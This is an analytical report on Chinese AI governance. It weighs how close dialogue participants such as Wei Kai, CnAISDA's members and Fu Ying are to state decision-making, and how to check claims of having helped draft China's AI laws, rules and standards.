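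CAICT also runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Elmgren and Guest think CAICT probably has a high degree of influence over the industry through this role. Companies also have a commercial reason to take part in CAICT's tests, since a good score helps them sell products. Influence over companies is different from influence over the ministry, but officials writing a rule need to know what companies can and will do, and an institute with that knowledge is useful to them.

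Wei's position is valuable mainly because CAICT takes part in the technical work behind the AI regulations that MIIT signs. If a colleague of Wei's finds that a proposed test does not work, they can report the problem to the ministry through ordinary office channels. A professor who found the same problem might have to publish an article and hope that officials read it, or wait for the next committee meeting.

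Membership of a large institute can also mislead. CAICT studies a wide range of technologies, and an expert on 5G networks there has no special access on AI. It is clear enough that Wei works on AI, since CnAISDA features Wei among its leaders, but Wei's post within CAICT still needs checking in Chinese. A department head deals with ministry officials regularly, while a researcher three levels down may have no contact with them. Wei's most direct connection is also to MIIT. A CAICT employee could have no inside access on a question that the CAC, the internet regulator, decides by itself, such as whether to approve a particular model.

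Employment inside the system also affects how to interpret what Wei says at a dialogue. A remark about testing may reflect the ministry's thinking, which makes it informative. It may also be the only remark Wei's superiors would approve. Neither possibility proves that Wei has instructions to deliver a message.

### CnAISDA

Wei, Zeng and Xue all belong to the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its representatives describe it as China's version of an AI safety institute, so members have good reason to mention it abroad and foreigners to be impressed by it, but how it was formed is a reason for more caution.

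Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese experts said they would like China to have one, and in July a major party meeting called for a system of AI safety supervision. There was also a diplomatic motive, since the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. People active in international AI policy told the Chinese that they had no chance of an invitation without an institute of their own. According to Sheehan, leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed through the late summer and autumn to control it.

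The result was a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among them. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body, which has done little work on AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent development interests alongside the safety experts.

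AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names the people on CnAISDA's website. Besides the three discussed above, they include Andrew Yao and Xu Wei of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory. Membership lists can leave out important people. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that the website did not mention Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who had been the network's main public advocate.

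CnAISDA's tie to the government has become somewhat clearer. Fu wrote at the launch that it had government support, without saying whose. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might be the sponsor. AI Frontiers reports that an NDRC official later publicly confirmed that the government backed the network, which is good evidence of support. The claim that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, though formally outside the government, rests on what unnamed people told Sheehan and others. None of these accounts cites an order or charter setting out what the NDRC can tell CnAISDA to do.

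These accounts are also not fully independent of one another. The AI Frontiers article is largely a shorter version of the paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest. Sheehan commented on drafts of that paper and has published with Singer. These researchers know the subject better than almost anyone outside China, and Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews. But if their contacts gave them a mistaken picture, all of these publications could repeat it.

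Singer and colleagues argue that the network's successful launch gave the experts involved more political capital and a stronger platform, which they might use to shape domestic policy. Sheehan finds it unclear whether the network has any power beyond that of its member institutions. It is hard to tell what membership adds because the network recruited members who were already prominent. Xue had advised a premier eleven years before the launch, and CAICT had been testing AI systems for seven years. If either of them affects a regulation now, their earlier positions would explain it at least as well as their membership.

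CnAISDA's limited resources support Sheehan's caution. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. It also had no website in Chinese, which is strange for a body that wanted attention from Chinese officials. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's purpose was to represent China in conversations abroad. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did.

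Singer and colleagues suggested treating the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China. At the conference, companies renewed CAICT's safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on advanced risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, which had signed the previous December, was not among them. CnAISDA also held several well-attended panels with foreign experts. These were respectable results for a five-month-old organisation, but the commitments were voluntary, and CAICT had obtained the original signatures before CnAISDA existed.

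CnAISDA membership would be stronger evidence of access to state decision-making if it gave members something they could not get otherwise, such as a right to see drafts of NDRC policy or a seat on a government working group that went to the network rather than to the member's home institution. Without such evidence, membership is mainly a sign that the government accepted a person as prominent enough to represent Chinese AI safety abroad. Wei Kai's job at CAICT is far stronger evidence of access than membership in CnAISDA.

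## Judging the access of former diplomats: the case of Fu Ying

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, founded CISS at Tsinghua University and speaks often about AI at Western conferences. Her case differs from those of Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Wei Kai because all her known government posts have ended. Her closeness to decision-makers therefore depends on which ties a senior diplomat keeps after leaving office, and on whether those ties are useful for AI matters.

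### Her posts and when they ended

Fu joined the Foreign Ministry in 1978, according to her official biography, CISS's *FU Ying*. The Boao Forum's *FU Ying* (2015) adds a first posting to Bucharest and many years as an interpreter for Chinese leaders. She therefore worked beside very senior people long before she had any authority of her own. In 1992, before she held the posts that foreigners usually cite, she went to Cambodia as China's first civilian UN peacekeeper.

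| Post | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambassador to the Philippines | 1998–2000 | Ended |
| Director-general of the ministry's Asian department | From 2000 | Ended |
| Ambassador to Australia | 2004–2007 | Ended |
| Ambassador to the United Kingdom | 2007–January 2010 | Ended |
| Vice minister, for European and then Asian affairs | 2010–2013 | Ended |
| Chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee and spokesperson, 12th National People's Congress | 2013–2018 | Ended |
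| Vice-chair of the same committee, 13th National People's Congress | 2018–2023 | Ended |
| Founding chair of CISS | From 2018 | Still uses the title |

Most of these dates come from the CISS biography, but two of its entries need correcting. It gives 2009 as the year she left London and became vice minister. Fu wrote in 2022 that she left London at the end of January 2010, and the State Council had appointed her vice minister earlier that month. This error matters little for judging her access today, but the other is more serious. The biography still lists her vice-chair post in the 13th congress as current, although a new congress took over in March 2023. An organiser who copied it would credit her with a seat she lost more than three years ago.

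Her position at CISS is also less clear than the title "founding chair" suggests. Tsinghua University announced on 31 October 2018 that she had become an adjunct professor and honorary dean of its Institute of International Relations, and by late December CISS was holding a two-day seminar outside Beijing. "Founding chair" describes something she did in 2018, so it stays accurate whether or not she still runs the centre. Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that she "now leads" it. But in December 2026 the CISS staff list names Da Wei as director and a deputy secretary of the university's party committee as head of the management committee, and does not include Fu. She may still have a great deal of informal influence there, but she probably doesn't control the centre's budget or hiring.

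She has also held posts outside diplomacy. The China Development Research Foundation's *Fu Ying*, a conference biography from March 2019, lists her as chair of the academic committee of the National Institute for Global Strategy, part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and as a specially invited vice-chair of an economic think tank. In either post, she could have met people whom the Foreign Ministry rarely meets. Both entries are more than seven years old and need checking.

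### What a retired senior diplomat keeps and loses

The careers of other senior diplomats give some idea of what usually happens after retirement. Li Zhaoxing was foreign minister and then chaired the congress committee that Fu later chaired. Peking University's *LI Zhaoxing* lists his later roles as president of the China Public Diplomacy Association and honorary president of two bodies for foreign affairs and former diplomats. Liu Jieyi, a former head of the ministry's Department of Arms Control, became a vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of the CPPCC, the national advisory body. Peking University's *LIU Jieyi* gives that title but also calls him the current head of the Taiwan Affairs Office, so the page mixes information from two dates.

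These careers show that the Chinese state keeps giving its former top diplomats public roles, often ones that involve talking to foreigners. They are poor evidence that serving officials ask these people for advice, since an honorary president may see the minister only once a year, at a reception.

Ties to former colleagues are the best-documented advantage a former diplomat keeps, and Glaser and Saunders found them among analysts who had begun in the Foreign Ministry. Fu spent some 35 years there and ran its Asian department, which means many of today's senior diplomats must have worked with or for her. She left the ministry in 2013, and this advantage shrinks each year as more of the people who knew her in office retire.

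The view that Fu Ying keeps the courtesies of her rank and that the ministry trusts her to speak abroad is an inference, based mainly on how often she appears. She has spoken or written from the Munich Security Conference for years, and a retired vice minister who embarrassed the government there would probably find it hard to keep going. The invitations come from outside the government. In 2020, for instance, she wrote on the CISS website that she had come to Munich as a member of the conference's advisory council. Beijing's tolerance of such a trip is some evidence of trust, but it does not authorize her to speak for the government.

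A channel for written reports is the most valuable form of access Fu could have kept, and the hardest to confirm. Some universities have such channels. GIIS (2021), an institute at a university in Guangdong, announced that it was one of eleven research institutes the Foreign Ministry had named "key cooperators" for policy research. It had first received the title in 2013, and several of its projects since then had earned an "excellent" grade. An institute with this title has an audience for its research in the ministry, regardless of who founded it. It is worth checking Chinese-language sources for a similar arrangement at CISS, which would be better evidence of access than Fu's biography.

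The losses are easier to state, although they too follow mostly from the nature of the office. A former vice minister can no longer order a department to write a paper, read embassy cables as they arrive, or take part in the ministry's decisions, and has to ask for favours instead. Fu's knowledge of current policy therefore depends on what other people are willing to tell her, and a foreigner who asks her what Beijing thinks may get an answer that is six months old. She also no longer has the vote she held as a congress deputy until 2023.

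### Her record on AI

Fu's public work on AI began soon after she founded CISS. In July 2019 she moderated an AI session at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, with speakers including experts from Brookings, the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation. According to CISS, she said China was "leading the world in this field" and cited two new sets of Chinese principles as evidence. Zeng Yi also spoke, as one of the drafters of the official set. The joint project with Brookings started three months later.

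Singer and colleagues credit Fu with leading work on another set of AI principles in 2019, which say among other things that AI should be safe and controllable. These are easy to confuse with the official principles, which a science ministry committee issued that June. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translates the official text, which also calls for safety and controllability. By Fu's own account, the national AI plan of 2017 had already done so. Her principles show an early interest in the subject but give no reason to think that the state took the phrase from her.

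The Brookings project is her most durable contribution. Her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* describes it as work on AI-enabled weapons, with norms such as a ban on using them against nuclear power plants and large dams. By February 2026 the agenda also covered loss of control and, according to CISS, AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. A younger colleague, Xiao Qian, now does much of the visible work.

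At the Paris summit in February 2025, Fu appeared on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who had led the International AI Safety Report. Someone asked why China had no AI safety institute. According to her published account, *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (2025), she answered that China had set up an equivalent network "with government support", meaning CnAISDA, and had chosen a network so that everyone could take part. She spoke at a closed dinner afterwards.

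She and Bengio then disagreed about open models, which anyone can download and modify. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports Fu's view that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that secrecy among the technology giants makes people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals can misuse open models, but conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. In a newspaper article that month, Fu also conceded that open models may be more vulnerable to misuse.

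Fu has also taken part in IDAIS, the scientists' dialogue, though Singer and colleagues do not mention this in their profile of her. Anyone citing her support for a particular IDAIS demand should check that she signed the statement containing it.

In February 2026 Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Three months later the US and Chinese presidents agreed to open official talks on AI. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because Fu was not the only Chinese expert making such appeals. In January Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had made a more specific request at Davos, calling for official AI talks to resume. Zhao works at the National Institute for Global Strategy, whose academic committee Fu chaired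 in 2019. Fu and Zhao may have coordinated, responded to the same signal from higher up, or simply agreed with each other.

### Messenger, importer of ideas or private voice

Foreigners who meet Fu tend to see her as someone who carries Beijing's messages out, someone who carries foreign ideas in, or a respected private person with her own opinions. The same speech can fit all three views, so it helps to look for evidence that would fit only one.

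If she carries messages, she should sometimes know things before they are public, and officials should later confirm them. The one clear example is from Paris, where she told the audience that the government supported CnAISDA. An official of the NDRC, the planning agency, later confirmed it. She evidently had good information and permission to use it. The permission could have come from a ministry, but it could equally have come from the institutions in the network, which had good reason to want a famous former ambassador to introduce them.

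Much of the other evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks, because it shows Fu repeating published policy, which anyone can do without instructions. Her remarks at a Beijing forum in November 2019, which CISS published, end with a quotation from Xi. Her later essay opens its section on Chinese policy with Xi's thought on diplomacy and goes through China's official initiatives one by one. She is good at this kind of outward communication, and as ambassador in London she wrote for British newspapers to defend China's position. These examples show that she accepts the official line and wants foreigners to understand it.

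Fu sometimes used similar wording before officials did. In 2019 she said that China and the United States, as the leading AI countries, bore significant responsibilities for governing AI. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in October 2026 that the two countries had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well. Chinese diplomats talk about the responsibility of major powers so often that this similarity does not show that she influenced him. A rare technical term that passed from a dialogue into a minister's speech would be much more informative.

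If Fu brings foreign ideas into China, they should appear in her writing for Chinese readers, or in CISS papers, before they appear in official texts. Her essay discusses Henry Kissinger's book on AI at length and mentions Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could come to control people, but it is in English and was published by a foreign institute. Her reports home from Munich are a better test. The 2026 report is available in English as a summary, *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*, which focuses on great-power politics and covers Marco Rubio's speech, Europe's view of China and Japan's hostility. It does not mention catastrophic AI risk, on which she had urged cooperation at the conference, though she may have reported on AI separately and in private.

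The evidence is better for her institution, CISS. Jiang (2026), in *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, noted that European and American experts at AI meetings around the conference shared a strong concern about misuse by non-state actors. CISS and Brookings discussed the same problem there. In May Xiao Qian published an article that named attacks by non-state actors as one of the most pressing risks. A week later, according to CISS, Xiao chaired a seminar on frontier AI with people from the army's National Defense University, Alibaba and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. This is a believable route for ideas from a Track 2 meeting to reach people who work for the Chinese state, but it doesn't show that they needed the meeting to learn about the risks. Researchers at CICIR, the institute that belonged to the Ministry of State Security, cited the International AI Safety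 Report on their own that month.

Someone who speaks for herself should sometimes say things that are awkward for her government. Fu came closest to this in Paris, where the BBC quoted her as saying that the Chinese "move faster" than the West "but it's full of problems". She also joked that Bengio's report was so long that she hadn't finished the translation. Both remarks are missing from her published account, where she calls the report "particularly thought provoking". An editor may have cut them for length, but the difference suggests that she speaks more freely than she writes. A reader who had only the published text would take her for a more official figure than she appeared on stage.

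Her defence of open models is harder to classify. Several of China's best-known AI companies release open models, so her argument served a national interest. But many Western researchers share this view, and she attributed it to China's "academic community and enterprises", not to the government.

The purely private reading fits badly with how Fu describes her own institution. In her founding statement for CISS, she said its two missions were to make judgments and suggestions for national foreign policy and to explain China's ideas and policies abroad. She wanted its research to be "thirst-quenching", meaning specific enough for policy-makers to use, and said that think tanks should serve the party, the country and the people. She built CISS to carry ideas in both directions, so it is odd to ask which of the two she "really" does. The record supports calling her a trusted explainer of Chinese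 policy who has some freedom in how she puts it. She probably also takes foreign ideas to officials, given her career and the centre's purpose, but there is hardly any public evidence of it.

An organiser can learn more by asking Fu Ying a question on which China has no published position. If she answers immediately and differs from other Chinese participants, the answer is probably her own. If she defers the question and a month later gives the same answer as two colleagues, she has probably consulted someone, though perhaps only those colleagues.

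### Whether Foreign Ministry ties help on AI

Contacts in the Foreign Ministry can lead to the top leadership, since the minister, Wang Yi, sits on the Politburo. It is worth checking whether Fu and Wang spent years in the same department, because an old working relationship with him would matter far more than honorary titles. The ministry also works on AI itself. It published China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and an assistant minister opened a training workshop for 37 countries in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). Fu's old colleagues are the people to persuade about what China should propose at the United Nations, or how it should talk to developing countries about AI.

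Fu's Foreign Ministry ties matter less for the talks with Washington. The Foreign Ministry announced the agreement to hold them in May, but a Commerce Ministry spokesperson reported in September that the first round had taken place, as part of the economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The agenda has also become more technical. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that he says they have agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. On the Chinese side, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and their institutes have the expertise for this work, and Fu has no publicly documented tie to the officials who run them. The economic think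 tank listed in her 2019 biography might once have given her a way to reach trade officials, but that is a guess.

Fu probably has even less access to decisions about China's domestic rules on model testing. The Foreign Ministry does not write those rules, and the regulator would listen politely to a former vice minister but might do little more. CISS may be more useful here than Fu herself. In July 2026 it helped to organise a closed CnAISDA seminar in Shanghai on testing and standards for frontier AI, which is much closer to the regulators' work than a speech in Munich.

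Fu's background matters most on military AI. The ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates AI diplomacy, and the Brookings talks began with weapons. In October 2026, a commentary on the CISS website argued that future China–US talks on military AI should cover lethal autonomous weapons. If the two governments take that up, diplomats and officers will have to do much of the negotiating, and Fu's contacts will be more useful than in a dialogue run by trade officials.

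## Finding out who took part in drafting laws, rules and standards

Fu Ying's public record consists of speeches, essays and meetings, but many other Chinese dialogue participants, particularly law professors and engineers, also say they helped write China's AI rules. If true, such a claim is better evidence of access than most titles, because the person must have dealt with the officials responsible for the text. But "took part in drafting" can mean writing half a regulation or answering one letter, and Chinese agencies seldom publish the names needed to check.

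### From an idea to a technical standard

The best model for checking such claims is Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). Sheehan breaks the finished text of a regulation into its terms and requirements, then traces each one back through drafts, state media, company reports and academic work. Sheehan also talked to people who had advised the drafters. The study covers two regulations from the CAC, China's internet regulator: the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or shopping app, and the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", meaning images, sound and text that AI generates or alters.

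Both regulations began with worries about online content. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. They were aimed mainly at the news app Toutiao, whose founder had denied that it needed an editor-in-chief. Deepfakes became an issue in February 2019, when someone replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a television drama.

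The CAC then commissioned a study. In early 2019 it asked CAICT's industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The members held workshops with companies and academics and drafted technical requirements, a certification scheme and an industry pledge. They attracted little publicity, but a slide deck the alliance posted on its website in 2020 summarises their first year. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of subjects for new rules.

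The CAC knows a great deal about controlling online content but less about the technical and legal details of AI, so it relies heavily on outside experts. It may consult more than a hundred of them on a single regulation. Most offer general ideas or feedback, but a few write parts of the text, sometimes in a formal expert drafting group (*zhuanjia qicao xiaozu*). The CAC does not always publish the members' names, though some scholars advertise their role.

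The agency has more than a dozen bureaus, and the one in charge of a regulation tends to call on experts it already knows, so a professor whom one bureau regularly consults may be unknown to another. The final text doesn't name the bureau in charge, but the notice inviting public comments gives the address for sending them. Sheehan inferred from such notices that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted both regulations, while the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the 2023 rules on generative AI.

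A draft goes to the other CAC bureaus, then other ministries, then the public, and then the ministries again. Comparing the public draft with the final version shows what changed late in the process. The CAC alone issued the August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms, but four agencies, including the market regulator, signed the final version that December. The final version added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, which Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely requested. A scholar who had recommended such a ban for years could easily take credit for it, perhaps wrongly.

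Technical standards then turn general duties into tests. In October 2023 TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published a draft standard for generative AI. It required each training dataset to contain less than 4 percent objectionable content, and each model to give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of prompts on sensitive subjects. Engineers probably have more say over these numbers than the law professors who advised on the regulation.

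| Stage | Where outside experts enter | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Public and scholarly debate | Articles, talks, company reports | Dates of publication; first use of a term in state media |
| Commissioned study | Committees and research projects | Project lists, slide decks, funding credits |
| Agency draft | Workshops, private consultation, expert drafting groups | Occasional lists of advisers; experts' own biographies |
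| Public comment | Letters and submissions | Differences between the draft and the final text |
| Final rule | Few openings, since ministries do most of the bargaining | List of signatories |
| Official explanation | Articles for an agency's website or the party press | Signed articles |
| Technical standard | Working groups of companies, institutes and universities | Project plans; drafters' names in the foreword |

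The stages often overlap or repeat. In late 2019, while the technical committee was still at work, the CAC issued two rough sets of rules that partly covered the same problems, and later replaced them with more detailed ones. Someone who contributed nothing to the 2021 text may have helped with its 2019 predecessor.

### Author, drafter, commenter, explainer

English biographies do not distinguish between four kinds of work. An expert drafter writes a proposed law that has no legal standing unless the state takes it up. A member of an official drafting group works on the actual text, invited by the body that will issue it. A commenter gives an opinion on someone else's draft. An explainer tells the public what a published text means and why it is needed.

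Membership of an official drafting group is the strongest evidence of access but the hardest to confirm. The Chinese wording in a biography helps a little. *Canyu qicao* (参与起草) means "took part in drafting", while *zhuanjia jiedu* (专家解读) means "expert interpretation" and is a common heading for explanatory articles. A claim to have drafted a regulation is more believable if the agency, a co-author or an official list of advisers confirms it.

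People who comment on China's draft laws leave almost no public trace. In June 2026 China's legislature published an official account of changes to a bill on lawsuits that state prosecutors bring in the public interest. Its staff had sent the draft to universities and research institutes, among others, and legislators had heard the views of "experts and scholars" at a meeting. The account lists the provinces they visited (Hebei, Zhejiang, Jiangxi and Hainan) but doesn't name any of the scholars. The legislature adopted the law on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A professor who filled in a university's reply to the draft can therefore truthfully claim to have contributed to a national law. By contrast, an American who testifies before Congress can usually point to a published statement.

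People who explain laws in public are much easier to find than those who draft them, because they sign their work. In 2026, for example, *Guangming Daily*, a party newspaper for intellectuals, published an article by the professor Zou Zugeng on AI and cybersecurity law, and the party journal *Qiushi* reprinted it. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese political texts, posted an English version in September. Publication in such places suggests that editors regard Zou as reliable, but it is not evidence that Zou saw any draft. Some people who explain a law know the text well because they helped draft it, so an explanatory article is a good reason to look for an earlier role.

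These articles can also reveal motives that are not stated in the rule itself. The deep synthesis regulation does not contain the word "deepfake", but according to an accompanying article, it was a response to the Central Committee's call for action on deepfakes.

### Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and the expert drafts

Expert drafts are easy to mistake for legislation because they have numbered articles and penalties. The best known, the *Model Law*, also has a blank for its effective date. A team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, released it in August 2023, three months after the State Council announced plans to work towards an AI law. The Chinese text names only a research group on AI ethics review and regulation. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of expert comments on the draft, identifies the team's leader as Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's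 office for research on cyber and information law.

DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) opens by crediting its editors, Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, so English readers see their names before those of the drafters. Ng and Zhou had no known part in writing the draft. Anyone who meets Concordia's staff at a dialogue should not mistake work on the translation for a role in the drafting.

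Zhou Hui's team proposed a "negative list" of higher-risk AI products and services. A company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the list, and would only have to register other products. A new National AI Office would run the system and decide on applications within 45 days, with a possible 10-day extension. Developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt for many uses) would have to set up an independent body of mostly outside members to supervise their work. People would have to be able to intervene or take over at any time while an AI product on the negative list was running by itself.

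The team said that its text should serve as a reference for legislators, which shows that it wanted access but not that it had any. Someone already working on an official text also has less need to publish a rival one, although scholars can do both.

Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024, this time published jointly by several institutes and universities, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) summarises an interview in which one co-author, Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua, discussed Version 2.0's sources. A rule on liability came directly from recent judgments of the Guangzhou Internet Court. The co-authors also drew on the EU's AI Act, including its sorting of systems by risk and its treatment of open-source AI. So at least some ideas had moved from state bodies to the scholars.

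Zhang Linghan is associated with a separate text from March 2024, usually called the scholars' draft. It is easy to confuse with Version 2.0, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek date the CASS draft to March, although the copy they cite is dated April. Zhang is a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law and served with Zeng Yi on the UN's advisory body on AI. In a 2024 law journal article, Zhang asked what kind of AI law China needs. Qiao-Franco and van Beek cite the article for the view that the government must work out how an AI law would fit with existing laws, and as part of a wider academic debate that gives development as much weight as regulation. Leading a draft and sitting on a UN panel make Zhang prominent in this debate, but neither is evidence of a place in an official drafting group.

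Zhejiang University released the second version of a more recent draft on 7 November 2026. According to a Cover News report that Cowhig translated in December 2026, the draft covers AI agents that place orders or make payments for people. Users would have to be able to set the agent's task, powers and time limit, and the agent could not widen its powers by reinterpreting the task. Li Wenlong, who helped write the draft, gave the example that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants could not then order the meal.

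The state has not adopted any of these texts as law. Parts of them could still appear in an eventual AI law, but an earlier case suggests caution. A government office asked the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua (not Zhou Hui) and a team to work on a privacy law. That request is real evidence of access. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. By the time officials took it up again, law and technology had changed so much that little of the draft is visible in the privacy law that took effect in 2021.

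### Where the AI law stands in late 2026

As of December 2026, China has no general AI law and has not published an official draft of one. In its plans for both 2023 and 2024, the State Council proposed sending a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Akin Gump noted in April 2024 that the public could not see this draft. The project then lost priority, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek attribute to more pressing economic problems.

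Officials showed more interest in 2026. In March the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The preface to the State Council's annual plan mentions comprehensive legislation, and China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) dates the plan to 11 May. The July AI newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree lists a call from the NDRC, the planning agency, to speed up the AI law.

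The legislature's own schedule is less encouraging, as none of the 34 bills listed for review in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan is an AI law. The "healthy development" of AI appears only in a lower category of preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies should continue researching and drafting, and which the Standing Committee will review if circumstances allow. At the session that ended on 6 November, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua did not mention an AI law in its report.

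Meanwhile, legislators have been adding AI provisions to other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes clauses on AI research, infrastructure, ethics and risk monitoring, but no negative list or National AI Office, the two most distinctive proposals from Zhou Hui's team. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two prominent scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University, favoured this order, with rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions are ready.

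A transport lawyer who isn't invited to AI dialogues may therefore have done more to shape AI legislation this year than the people who wrote the expert drafts. For the general law, the best question to ask a participant is whether the Ministry of Justice has consulted them. The ministry does much of the State Council's legislative work, and in May one of its vice ministers spoke about its plans for AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026).

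### The 2021 norms and the TC260 framework

Two texts are less ambitious than the expert drafts but had official standing from the day they appeared. The first is the 2021 ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. The committee included ministry officials and experts from bodies such as CAICT, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua. The norms cover the management, development, supply and use of AI, and carry no penalties.

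Among dialogue participants, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi have the strongest claim to have contributed to this text, because of their seats on the committee. But the committee published the norms in its own name, so the text doesn't show who wrote the clause on human control, or whether either of them argued for it. Sheehan counts China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative among the later texts that drew on the ministry's expert committees. If Sheehan is right, the committee's work influenced Chinese diplomacy more than its lack of legal force would suggest.

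The second text is AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a risk framework that TC260 and CNCERT published in 2025. Companies do not have to follow it. The first version, from September 2024, was published with the stated aim of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 also published that version in English, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek take as a sign that it was meant for foreign readers. Version 2.0 has clearer domestic consequences because TC260 is basing technical standards on it.

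Praising Framework 2.0 abroad or working at a well-known laboratory does not show that a dialogue participant helped draft it. But staff at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could well have advised CNCERT on the framework. In October 2023 the two institutions, CNCERT, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei launched a committee on AI safety governance, which later had members from 58 organisations. Both institutions also belong to CnAISDA.

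CAICT's industry alliance had founded a committee with almost the same name a month earlier, under Shi Lin, the CAICT director who also led the 2019 study on algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, while CNCERT and TC260 come under the CAC. A biography that lists only "AI safety governance committee" could refer to either committee, so the researcher needs the Chinese name of the parent organisation.

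TC260's new working group on AI safety (WG9) should leave better records. The foreword of a Chinese national standard normally lists the drafting organisations and main drafters. Project plans are published before the standards themselves, and Merits & Tree's June 2026 newsletter reports that TC260 issued plans for three voluntary cybersecurity standards that month. A participant named in several WG9 standards about loss of control very likely has regular contact with the people who write China's tests. A single credit is weaker evidence, because a company may join a working group mainly to follow what its competitors are doing.

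### Who copied whom: the ten-day filing rule

Suppose China passes an AI law in 2028 with an article that gives companies ten working days after launching a service to register it. Article 44 of Zhou Hui's draft has almost the same rule. It gives providers ten working days to file their name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a safety self-assessment and the information for public display. A reader who compared only these two texts would conclude that the state had copied the scholars.

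But the CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms already had the ten-day limit and a very similar list, and the CAC had set the same limit for blockchain services in 2019. Zhou Hui's team most likely took the clause from the regulator and extended it to other kinds of AI. The matching words would therefore be almost no evidence of Zhou's influence on the 2028 law.

The idea of an algorithm registry is also hard to trace to one person. In the earliest public proposal Sheehan found, from 2016, the legal scholar Liu Deliang wanted the search engine Baidu to register its search algorithm. A student had died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. Years later, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms used by city agencies. Chinese officials have long kept registries of everything from building projects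 to websites, so they may have come up with the idea themselves. Sheehan does not choose between these explanations.

An unusual term in a regulation is better evidence of its source than a familiar procedure. "Deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before May 2020, when Tencent's research institute proposed it as a more neutral name than "deepfake". Less than two years later, the CAC used it in the title of a draft regulation. The term very likely came from Tencent's report, but it is unclear whether the company's lobbyists pressed for it or officials picked it up on their own. Tencent may not have been pleased with the result, because its report described many harmless uses of AI-generated media and the regulation covered these too, whereas officials had earlier been concerned mainly with face-swapping.

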